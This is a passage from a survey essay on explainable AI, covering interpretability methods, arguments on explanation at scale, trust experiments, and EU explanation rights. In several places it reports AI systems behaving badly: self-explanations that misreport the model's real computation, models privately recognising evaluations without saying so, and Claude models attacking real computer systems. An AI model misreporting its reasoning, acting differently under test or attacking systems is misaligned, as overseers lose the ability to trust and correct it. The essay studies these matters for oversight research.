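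From 2023, many researchers looked for meaning in combinations of neurons instead. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's guide to the field, gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 "bread". A combination with a meaning like this is called a *feature*. The three neurons in this example can represent three features, and thousands of neurons can represent millions.

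To find features, researchers commonly train a second, smaller network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each list of activations **x** from only a few of them:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx \mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,\qquad \text{with most } f_i=0$$

Here **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is the direction of one feature and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. The researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature using their own judgement, which can be wrong.

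*Circuit tracing* tracks how features influence one another. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable copy built from features, run one prompt through it, and calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. They draw the strongest links as a graph, then change some of the features in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

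In an example Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for capitals, led to "Austin". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not need this intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a heat map provides, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and then made the change.

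The same project showed that a model's explanation of its work can differ from its internal computation. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the approximate size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method is a correct way to add the numbers, but it did not match the computation they had traced.

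Such cases account for only part of what models do. Anthropic reported that its tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and its published examples came from that quarter. Each graph the tracing produces also describes a single short prompt and leaves out some of the computation. No one has a comparable figure for how much of a model's overall behaviour researchers can explain.

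Better tools can recover more of the intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a method for reading the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example. An earlier version averaged measurements from many positions in many texts, but some measurements were noisy enough to spoil the result. The new version groups similar activations, treats each group separately and largely discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than two older methods. They present the work as an early, informal result.

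### What the laboratories expect from interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that this research is urgent. He holds that people cannot stop AI progress but can steer it, and sets a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That goal is less than a complete understanding of a model, but still far more than explaining a quarter of short prompts.

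The research was already in trouble by then. According to Astral Codex Ten, techniques that worked on tiny models failed on real ones, and different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. When researchers tried to use their maps for practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods usually worked at least as well.

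In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, with experiments to measure progress (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being evaluated, in which adding a simple adjustment to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work.

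Anthropic's team made a similar move. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into components, but that over the past year its priorities shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigators increasingly need to know what led a model to misbehave, for example when Claude models attacked real computer systems. Another is that models are becoming harder to monitor, which increases the need for tools that inspect activations directly.

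Both teams lowered their ambitions for complete understanding and found more immediate uses for partial understanding. Their decisions are evidence that the original programme was slow to produce useful results, but they don't establish that it is impossible. One researcher has recently argued that it is much easier than the field believed.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped develop the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his new view that most neurons have one central concept, which researchers failed to recognise. For example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape. In early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" had one main function, often with small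 related offshoots. Another 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

Some OpenAI employees called the result historic, but several interpretability researchers were much less impressed. Mowshowitz considers it important but warns against comparing the 90 per cent with an earlier estimate of 1.7 per cent, because the two figures measure different things. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

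The 90 per cent refers to individual neurons, so it is weak evidence of how much behaviour researchers can explain. Someone could name the concept behind every neuron and still not know how thousands of them combined to produce one loan refusal. Researchers determined to find a unifying concept may also find one that isn't there. The most convincing check would be to predict, from the names alone, what changing the neurons will do.

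### Whether explanation must lose to scale

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues more generally that such efforts will fall behind however good the tools become. Too much information overwhelms readers, so an explanation can contain only a limited amount. Anything short of a complete list of the model's parameters and activations loses some information about how it reached a prediction. As models grow, explanations therefore have to leave out more, and Sarkar concludes that they become further removed from the predictions they explain.

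If a reader can absorb *C* pieces of information and a full account of the model contains *N*, an explanation the reader can absorb includes at most *C*/*N* of that account. Making the model ten times larger reduces that share to a tenth of what it was. Pictures may help readers absorb somewhat more, as Sarkar acknowledges, but *N* has grown from the few dozen rules or weights of a simple model to hundreds of billions of parameters.

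The training data pose a similar problem. Sarkar estimates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would have needed nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. Without the data, one may be able to describe what a model does but not how it came to be that way. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course from the motion of the water while ignoring the valley.

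Afroogh and colleagues describe a related conflict, which they call the deep-versus-superficial paradox. No explanation of a large model is both deep enough to be faithful and simple enough for its users to read. A chain of thought is an example of a readable explanation, and a full map of features and circuits would be a deep one.

Both arguments also depend on the assumption that whatever an explanation leaves out matters to the person reading it, which is often false. Sarkar gives the example of an employee who arrives late and explains that the bus was cancelled. The explanation omits almost everything that happened in the employee's brain and in the city that morning, but it is true and answers the question. Sarkar also notes that engineers predict how water flows through a pipe with equations that ignore individual molecules, and concludes that some behaviour of very large models may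 be explainable and some not.

The reply depends on Sarkar's distinction between incomplete scientific models, which leave out a feature of the world, and incorrect ones, which assert that the feature is absent. The same distinction applies to explanations. "You would have been approved with two fewer late payments" omits nearly all of the bank's model, but the bank can test it by running the application again with two fewer late payments. The result will be just as conclusive for a model with a trillion parameters as for a scorecard with ten lines. *C*/*N* is close to zero for the trillion-parameter model, but that doesn't affect whether the explanation is true.

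This kind of summary works because the applicant only wants to know what would have changed the decision, so someone can select the relevant fact and check it. A claim that something never happens is much harder to support. Someone who claims that a model never uses ethnicity, or has no tendency to deceive its operators, would have to know about all the parts and situations that a summary leaves out. This is especially difficult for a larger model, because there are more places where an exception could occur. The compression argument is therefore much stronger against assurances about a whole model than against explanations of particular decisions.

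Detailed explanations of a model's internals can be hard to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), at Anthropic, note in *Circuits Updates* that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or word choice. If 50 features are active at each of 500 fragments of text, a reader has 25,000 activations to examine. In their experiment, the researchers instead averaged a model's activations over a whole turn of the conversation before looking for features, which in this example leaves 50 to examine.

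In one conversation, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and it wrongly answered 95. The detailed features concerned digits, arithmetic and number systems, while the strongest averaged feature identified incorrect answers to number puzzles. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged both kinds of feature on a set of conversations. It chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten more often when using the detailed features (95 per cent) than the averaged ones (74 per cent).

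The summary lost information, as Sarkar predicts, but was better for finding out what had gone wrong in the conversation. Afroogh and colleagues are right that depth and readability conflict, though here the readable version was incomplete but not false. The evidence is limited because the experiment used a small model, another AI system did the judging, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

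*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious method that produces its summaries in ordinary English. It trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The closer the result is to the original, the more information the description must have carried, so the method tests each summary against the model's internals instead of relying on whether it sounds plausible.

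Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped its researchers find cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without writing that it was one. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a model deliberately given harmful training, agents with the descriptions did better than agents without them.

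Rebuilding the activations from a description doesn't prove that the description is true. It could include details that the second copy ignores, or phrases that the two copies use with a meaning other than the ordinary one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

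Cammarata offers a different challenge to the compression argument. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, larger models have narrower neurons whose meanings are easier to recognise, and each neuron that researchers understand helps them interpret its neighbours. If that is right, a larger model has more parts, but they are easier to read. Sarkar's limit would still apply to anyone trying to take in all the parts at once, but researchers could build a reliable map and consult the section they needed.

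A correct account of a model's internals may be of little use to most people, however. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe a high-school student who wanted ChatGPT to summarise texts for homework. When one of the researchers asked it to summarise a paper they had written, it invented the authors' names and added a third dimension to a framework that had two. Knowing what activates neuron 2142 would not have helped the student avoid such errors. Ehsan and Riedl suggest breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check. Mistakes in those answers are a sign that the main answer may also be wrong. This method requires no access to the internals and helps the student decide whether to rely on a summary, but it doesn't explain why the model made the error.

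### The forecast for 2028

In 2023, AI researchers doubted that users would soon be able to learn the real reasons for a model's choices. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group asked 912 researchers whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a particular choice. It defined "true reasons" as a correct explanation of the system's internal decision-making that humans can understand, whether or not the decision itself is correct.

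Only 20 per cent of respondents thought the chance was better than even. The median answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a probability of 10 to 40 per cent. Asked whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, the median respondent gave an even chance. About 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part. Grace and colleagues caution that expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster.

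At the end of 2026, just over a year before 2028, the doubters appear to have been right about users. Specialists can recover some of the true reasons for some outputs, as they did with Dallas and Austin, and Anthropic has released trained versions of its description method for popular open models. But a customer who asks a commercial chatbot why it gave an answer still gets only more text from the same model, and in the hint tests such text often left out an influence that had changed the answer.

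## What explanations do to people's trust and decisions

A correct explanation of the bank's model improves the loan officer's decisions only if it leads the officer to follow the model more often when it is right or less often when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations have this effect on doctors, students and paid online participants, usually by comparing the decisions people make when given AI advice with and without explanations.

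### Why more trust is not the goal

Suppose an AI system gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right about 80 of them. A person accepts 80 per cent of the right advice and 50 per cent of the wrong advice. Rejecting wrong advice on a yes-or-no question means giving the right answer, so the person makes 74 correct decisions, 64 by accepting right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice, compared with 80 if they had agreed with the AI every time.

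The table shows two things that could happen when someone adds explanations.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 80% (64 of 80) | 50% (10 of 20) | 74 |
| Persuasive explanations | 90% (72 of 80) | 60% (12 of 20) | 80 |
| Informative explanations | 90% (72 of 80) | 30% (6 of 20) | 86 |

The persuasive explanations make the person more willing to accept any advice, good or bad. The person's score rises by six but is still no better than the AI's alone, and the person now accepts 12 of the AI's errors instead of ten. The informative explanations help the person tell good advice from bad, so the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

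In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and the person accepts a share *a* of the right advice and *b* of the wrong advice, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

If an explanation makes people more likely to follow the AI by the same amount *d* whether the AI is right or wrong, their accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)*d*, where *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right. This change is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. An experiment can therefore find that explanations improve accuracy even if they only persuaded people to follow the AI more often. To rule this out, researchers have to measure how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong separately.

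*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot study in which the AI's advice was always correct. Anything that made participants follow the advice more often would have made them more accurate, so the study cannot show whether explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have had different effects.

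### A small rise in trust

Explanations tend to raise trust, but only slightly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it (their text also gives the figure as 0.194). Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in trust. They call the relationship moderate in their abstract and weak in their results, but "weak" is the better description because moderate correlations start at 0.3 on the scale they use.

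Even this figure is uncertain. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistical indicators, but by their count, 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. It is hard to see how those methods would yield a correlation. The results also varied much more between studies than chance would explain.

Studies of clinicians have found similarly mixed results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on their complexity and coherence. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

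Trust is also a poor guide to how well people decide. In one study Rosenbacke reviewed, 223 doctors examined X-rays with and without explanatory annotations. The annotations made doctors without specialist radiology training more accurate but did not clearly help radiologists, and neither group became noticeably more confident in its diagnoses. In another study, 41 clinicians were more inclined to accept AI recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.

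People may not know whether an explanation influenced them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. For each patient, they saw either no extra information, what other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list of the most important features. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions, so satisfaction surveys are weak evidence that an explanation works.

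### What explanations add to AI advice

Many of these experiments are small, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. To put different measures of performance on one scale, they divide the difference between two groups by the spread of individual results:

$$\text{standardised gain}=\frac{\text{average with support}-\text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

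If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a standardised gain of 0.5 means five points.

Comparing people who receive AI advice and explanations with people who receive no help measures the combined value of the advice and the explanations. To measure the value of the explanations alone, researchers have to compare the first group with people who receive the same advice without explanations.

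*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles, found that people given AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no support, but only 0.09 better than people given AI advice without explanations. If scores had a standard deviation of ten points, those gains would be about five points and less than one point. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), produced similar estimates of 0.59 and 0.07, the second of which was not statistically significant.

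Even 0.09 may be too high, because much of the apparent benefit may come from weak methods. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or the removal of participants after they had joined a group. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.38).

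A small average could hide large benefits in some settings and large harms in others. Schemmer's team estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Haag's larger collection gives less support to this idea. Five of its 68 comparisons accounted for most of the variation. Removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, but the other 63 were fairly consistent, with a small average gain of 0.10.

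The kind of explanation made no significant difference either. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which tell people what change would have led to a different output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 participants without expert knowledge preferred counterfactuals to LIME and another attribution method. Counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The two findings come from different tasks, but they are another reason not to assume that people decide better with the explanations they like.

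The same review describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction alone and to 88.5 per cent with both. Only the first improvement was statistically significant.

A more demanding test is whether people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this test to 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

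Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results from 420 papers. Overall, people working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35). But this time, explanations were linked to larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002).

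That result does not show that explanations helped people recognise errors, because people can improve on their own performance simply by accepting more advice from a good AI, as in the example of the 100 cases. The studies with explanations may also have differed from the others in ways that affected the results, and the analysis tested many study characteristics one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory and call for controlled experiments.

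### Clinicians and a biased model

Explanations should be most useful when a model is wrong for a reason an expert can recognise. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, the 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Of these, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

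Each clinician assessed nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. The first two cases had no AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' normal accuracy. The next six included predictions from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

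The biased models relied on the wrong features. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its explanations, heat maps laid over the X-rays, highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Another model associated heart failure with being overweight, and its heat maps highlighted body fat. The researchers expected clinicians to notice these errors.

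| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, no explanation | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model, heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model, heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points of accuracy that the clinicians lost by following the biased models. MDedge reports that the loss came mainly from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, and that the explanations did little to prevent this. Jabbour told MDedge that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance on the biased models.

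The explanations in this trial correctly showed that the model was flawed, but the people who saw them did not act on it. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand both what an explanation shows and what it means. A heat map shows where a model found useful information, but not what the information was, so a doctor who sees a highlighted spine still has to work out that the model is responding to the patient's age. A sentence saying that the model gives everyone over 80 a high risk of pneumonia might have been easier to reject, but the trial did not test one.

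The trial's results may not carry over exactly to a hospital, because it was an online survey whose participants were younger than average and were not treating real patients. But the results are still a problem for regulators who rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

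### Language models that argue for their answers

A language model can explain itself in fluent prose, which is easier to follow than a heat map and may also be more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on high-school graduates. Each participant saw eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

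The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answers. The second also saw the model's full written reasoning, the third a summary of that reasoning, the fourth an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth arguments for and against the answer. Half the answers were wrong, so participants could not improve their scores by indiscriminately accepting more of them.

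| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. But the full reasoning left it almost unchanged while increasing acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, and it led to as many correct judgments as the two-sided arguments. Even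 the summaries, which resemble what commercial chatbots usually show, slightly increased acceptance of right answers and slightly reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 per cent, in the group that saw no explanation, compared with 41.9 per cent with the full reasoning and 40.9 per cent with the two-sided arguments. Palod's team attributes the high figure to participants' inability to judge an answer given without an explanation, but this implies that the explanations helped them.

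Each acceptance rate in the study comes from about 100 judgments, so chance alone could easily move it by five percentage points. That is more than the increase in wrong answers accepted with the one-sided argument. The advantage of two-sided arguments is promising but needs a larger test.

Palod and colleagues cite other studies that support their concern. In a 2025 experiment with general-knowledge questions, Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Also in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that people who saw language models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. In a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, people who saw explanations one at a time rated responses as equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful.

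### Why people accept bad advice that comes with reasons

People may take an explanation as a sign of competence, which is often sensible when it comes from another person. A colleague who can give detailed reasons has probably thought about the problem. But a language model can produce equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, so its explanations are weaker evidence of competence. Palod and colleagues suggest that written reasoning persuades people because it resembles how a human expert would work through a problem.

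Their participants' ratings fit this idea. People accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but only 36 per cent when they said it had not. They judged 56 per cent of the answers correctly in the first case and 67 per cent in the second. The two sets of answers may have differed in other ways, but finding the reasoning helpful did not guarantee that people judged the answer well.

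The ratings also suggest an illusion of understanding. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided argument to support R1's answer after R1 had given it, so the argument did not describe how R1 had reached that answer.

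An explanation can also change how much weight people give to different information. In an experiment on investment decisions cited by Haag, feature-based explanations had this effect and sometimes made people's decisions worse. Some people use explanations only to confirm their first judgment. Rosenbacke describes interviews that found this among some physicians and pharmacists.

Many people skipped the explanations. Some were not interested, and others found them irrelevant, too complex or slow to read. Checking advice takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that the effort isn't worthwhile. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) treats overreliance as partly the result of this choice.

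In a simplified version of that idea, let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* the cost to the person of accepting wrong advice, and *c* the cost of checking it. If a check always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when

$$q\,L>c$$

Suppose one recommendation in five is wrong, and each wrong one that the loan officer accepts causes an hour of extra work later. Checking then saves an average of 12 minutes per recommendation, so a two-minute check is worth the officer's time but a 20-minute check is not. If only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, the average saving falls to 1.2 minutes, and even the two-minute check is not worth the officer's time. That check may still be well worth making for the applicant's sake, because the applicant loses much more than an hour from a wrongful refusal. People who decide on behalf of others therefore have too little reason to check, and even less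 as AI becomes more reliable.

Vasconcelos tested the idea in five studies, in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. How much they overrelied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand and how large the reward for success was. The last study estimated the value of different explanations by adapting a psychological method that measures how much reward people will give up to avoid mental effort. Vasconcelos concludes that explanations can reduce overreliance when the benefits of engaging with them outweigh the effort.

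### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that they rarely make this possible. In a maze, for example, checking a route is much easier than finding one. If the AI draws a line from the entrance to the exit, a person only has to see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, a list of the features that influenced a model may be accurate without giving the person any way to tell whether the answer is right.

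The loan officer faces the same difficulty. If the explanation is that the applicant's debts raised her estimated risk by six percentage points, the officer cannot check whether six is correct. But if the explanation is that she still owes money on a car loan, the officer can spend a minute looking for a receipt showing that she has repaid it, and finding one could reverse the decision.

However, it can only reveal an error in the facts. The officer cannot check the prediction that she will fail to repay until the loan is due. People can check the answers to mazes and exam problems on the spot, but many important decisions depend on predictions. Experiments with mazes may therefore overstate how much explanations can help a bank, or a court estimating whether someone will reoffend.

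Some explanations of language models' answers also make the answers easier to check. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Readers who open a source can compare it with the answer. Arguments against an answer may also help by pointing to the step most likely to be wrong.

The person also needs enough knowledge to use the explanation. Palod's team asked participants how familiar they were with each problem. Those who thought they might solve it with more time judged 64 per cent of the answers correctly with two-sided arguments, and 47 per cent when they saw only the answer. Those who said they already knew the solution did best with no explanation, judging 80 per cent correctly. These groups were small, but it makes sense that explanations would help most when people can follow them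 but would struggle to judge the answer on their own.

An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows how much a person's own ability matters when they work with AI. Participants received AI predictions and, in some cases, descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of problem. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

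Human oversight therefore works best on tasks that people already do better than the AI. Across all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when people were better alone, but a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. To overcome that loss, an explanation would have to help people spot errors that they could not have found themselves.

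Designers have tried to make people think harder before they accept advice. The physicians and pharmacists in Rosenbacke's review helped develop several ways to do this, including an extra step to confirm a decision, alternative recommendations that challenge the user's assumptions, and training. Such measures can make people more sceptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, several interventions reduced overreliance on language models but did not improve appropriate reliance.

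In the example of the 100 cases, suppose a warning reduces acceptance of wrong advice from 50 to 30 per cent and acceptance of right advice from 80 to 70 per cent. The person now accepts six of the AI's 20 errors instead of ten, but also rejects eight more of its 80 correct recommendations, so the number of correct decisions falls from 74 to 70. The warning may still be worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

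Confidence scores have a similar limitation. In a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, they helped people adjust their trust in the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate. If the AI gives ten recommendations with 80 per cent confidence, a person may correctly expect two of them to be wrong but not know which two.

Letting people question the system may be more useful. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations. Systems that adapted their explanations through interaction with the user contributed most to understanding but were the least common. With such a system, the loan officer could ask what would happen if the car loan had been repaid, instead of working it out from a list of contributions.

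Another option is to stop asking people to review every recommendation. To improve on the AI alone, a person has to correct more of its errors than the number of right answers they reject:

$$(1-p)(1-b)>p\,(1-a)$$

If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, a reviewer has five errors to correct. A reviewer who catches all five but rejects 6 per cent of the correct advice makes 5.7 new mistakes on average, and so does worse than the AI alone. Reviewing every case would improve the results only if better explanations made people almost perfect at recognising good advice.

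The bank could instead send the officer only the ten applications whose documents conflict with the data the model used. Suppose these include four of the model's five errors. If the officer corrects three of them and wrongly overrules the model once, the number of correct decisions rises from 95 to 97. With ten files to read instead of a hundred, the officer also has more time to check each explanation.

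Few researchers have tested dividing a task between people and AI in advance. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, and their average gain over the better of the two working alone was not statistically significant. In the larger 2026 analysis, dividing the work was linked to better results compared with people alone and with the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this link, too, may reflect other features of the experiments.

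## Explanation as a means of holding decision-makers to account

The applicant has a much stronger incentive than the loan officer to look for a mistake. She also knows things that are not in the file, for example that a recorded default belongs to someone else with the same name. An explanation could therefore be useful to her even if it doesn't help the officer. But it must contain something she can dispute, and someone must have the power to act on her objection.

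### From refusal to remedy

What the applicant needs to know depends on what she wants to do about the refusal.

| What she wants to do | What she needs to know | What the bank has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to object | Whether software played a part, and the main reasons | Reasons that are true of this decision |
| Correct the file | Which facts about her the bank used, and their source | A copy of the data |
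| Decide whether to apply again | What would have changed the result | Results of running the model on altered data |
| Dispute the policy | Why the bank counts a given fact against people | A justification from the people who set the policy |
| Appeal | Who can reverse the decision | A person or office with that authority |

People need different kinds of information to challenge a decision on different grounds. If the bank refused the applicant a loan because her file lists somebody else's default, a letter may truthfully tell her that it would have approved a loan €5,000 smaller, but she needs a copy of the file to find the mistake. If the file is correct and she thinks it unfair to count parental leave against her, she needs someone at the bank to defend the policy.

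Nothing in the table requires the model's parameters. The bank can rerun the model to find out what would have changed the result, and only people can justify a policy. Discrimination is harder to establish, and one applicant's letter is not enough. To show that the bank treats women worse than men with similar records, someone with access to the bank's data or model must compare many applicants.

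### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

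Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the phrase appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does amount to one.

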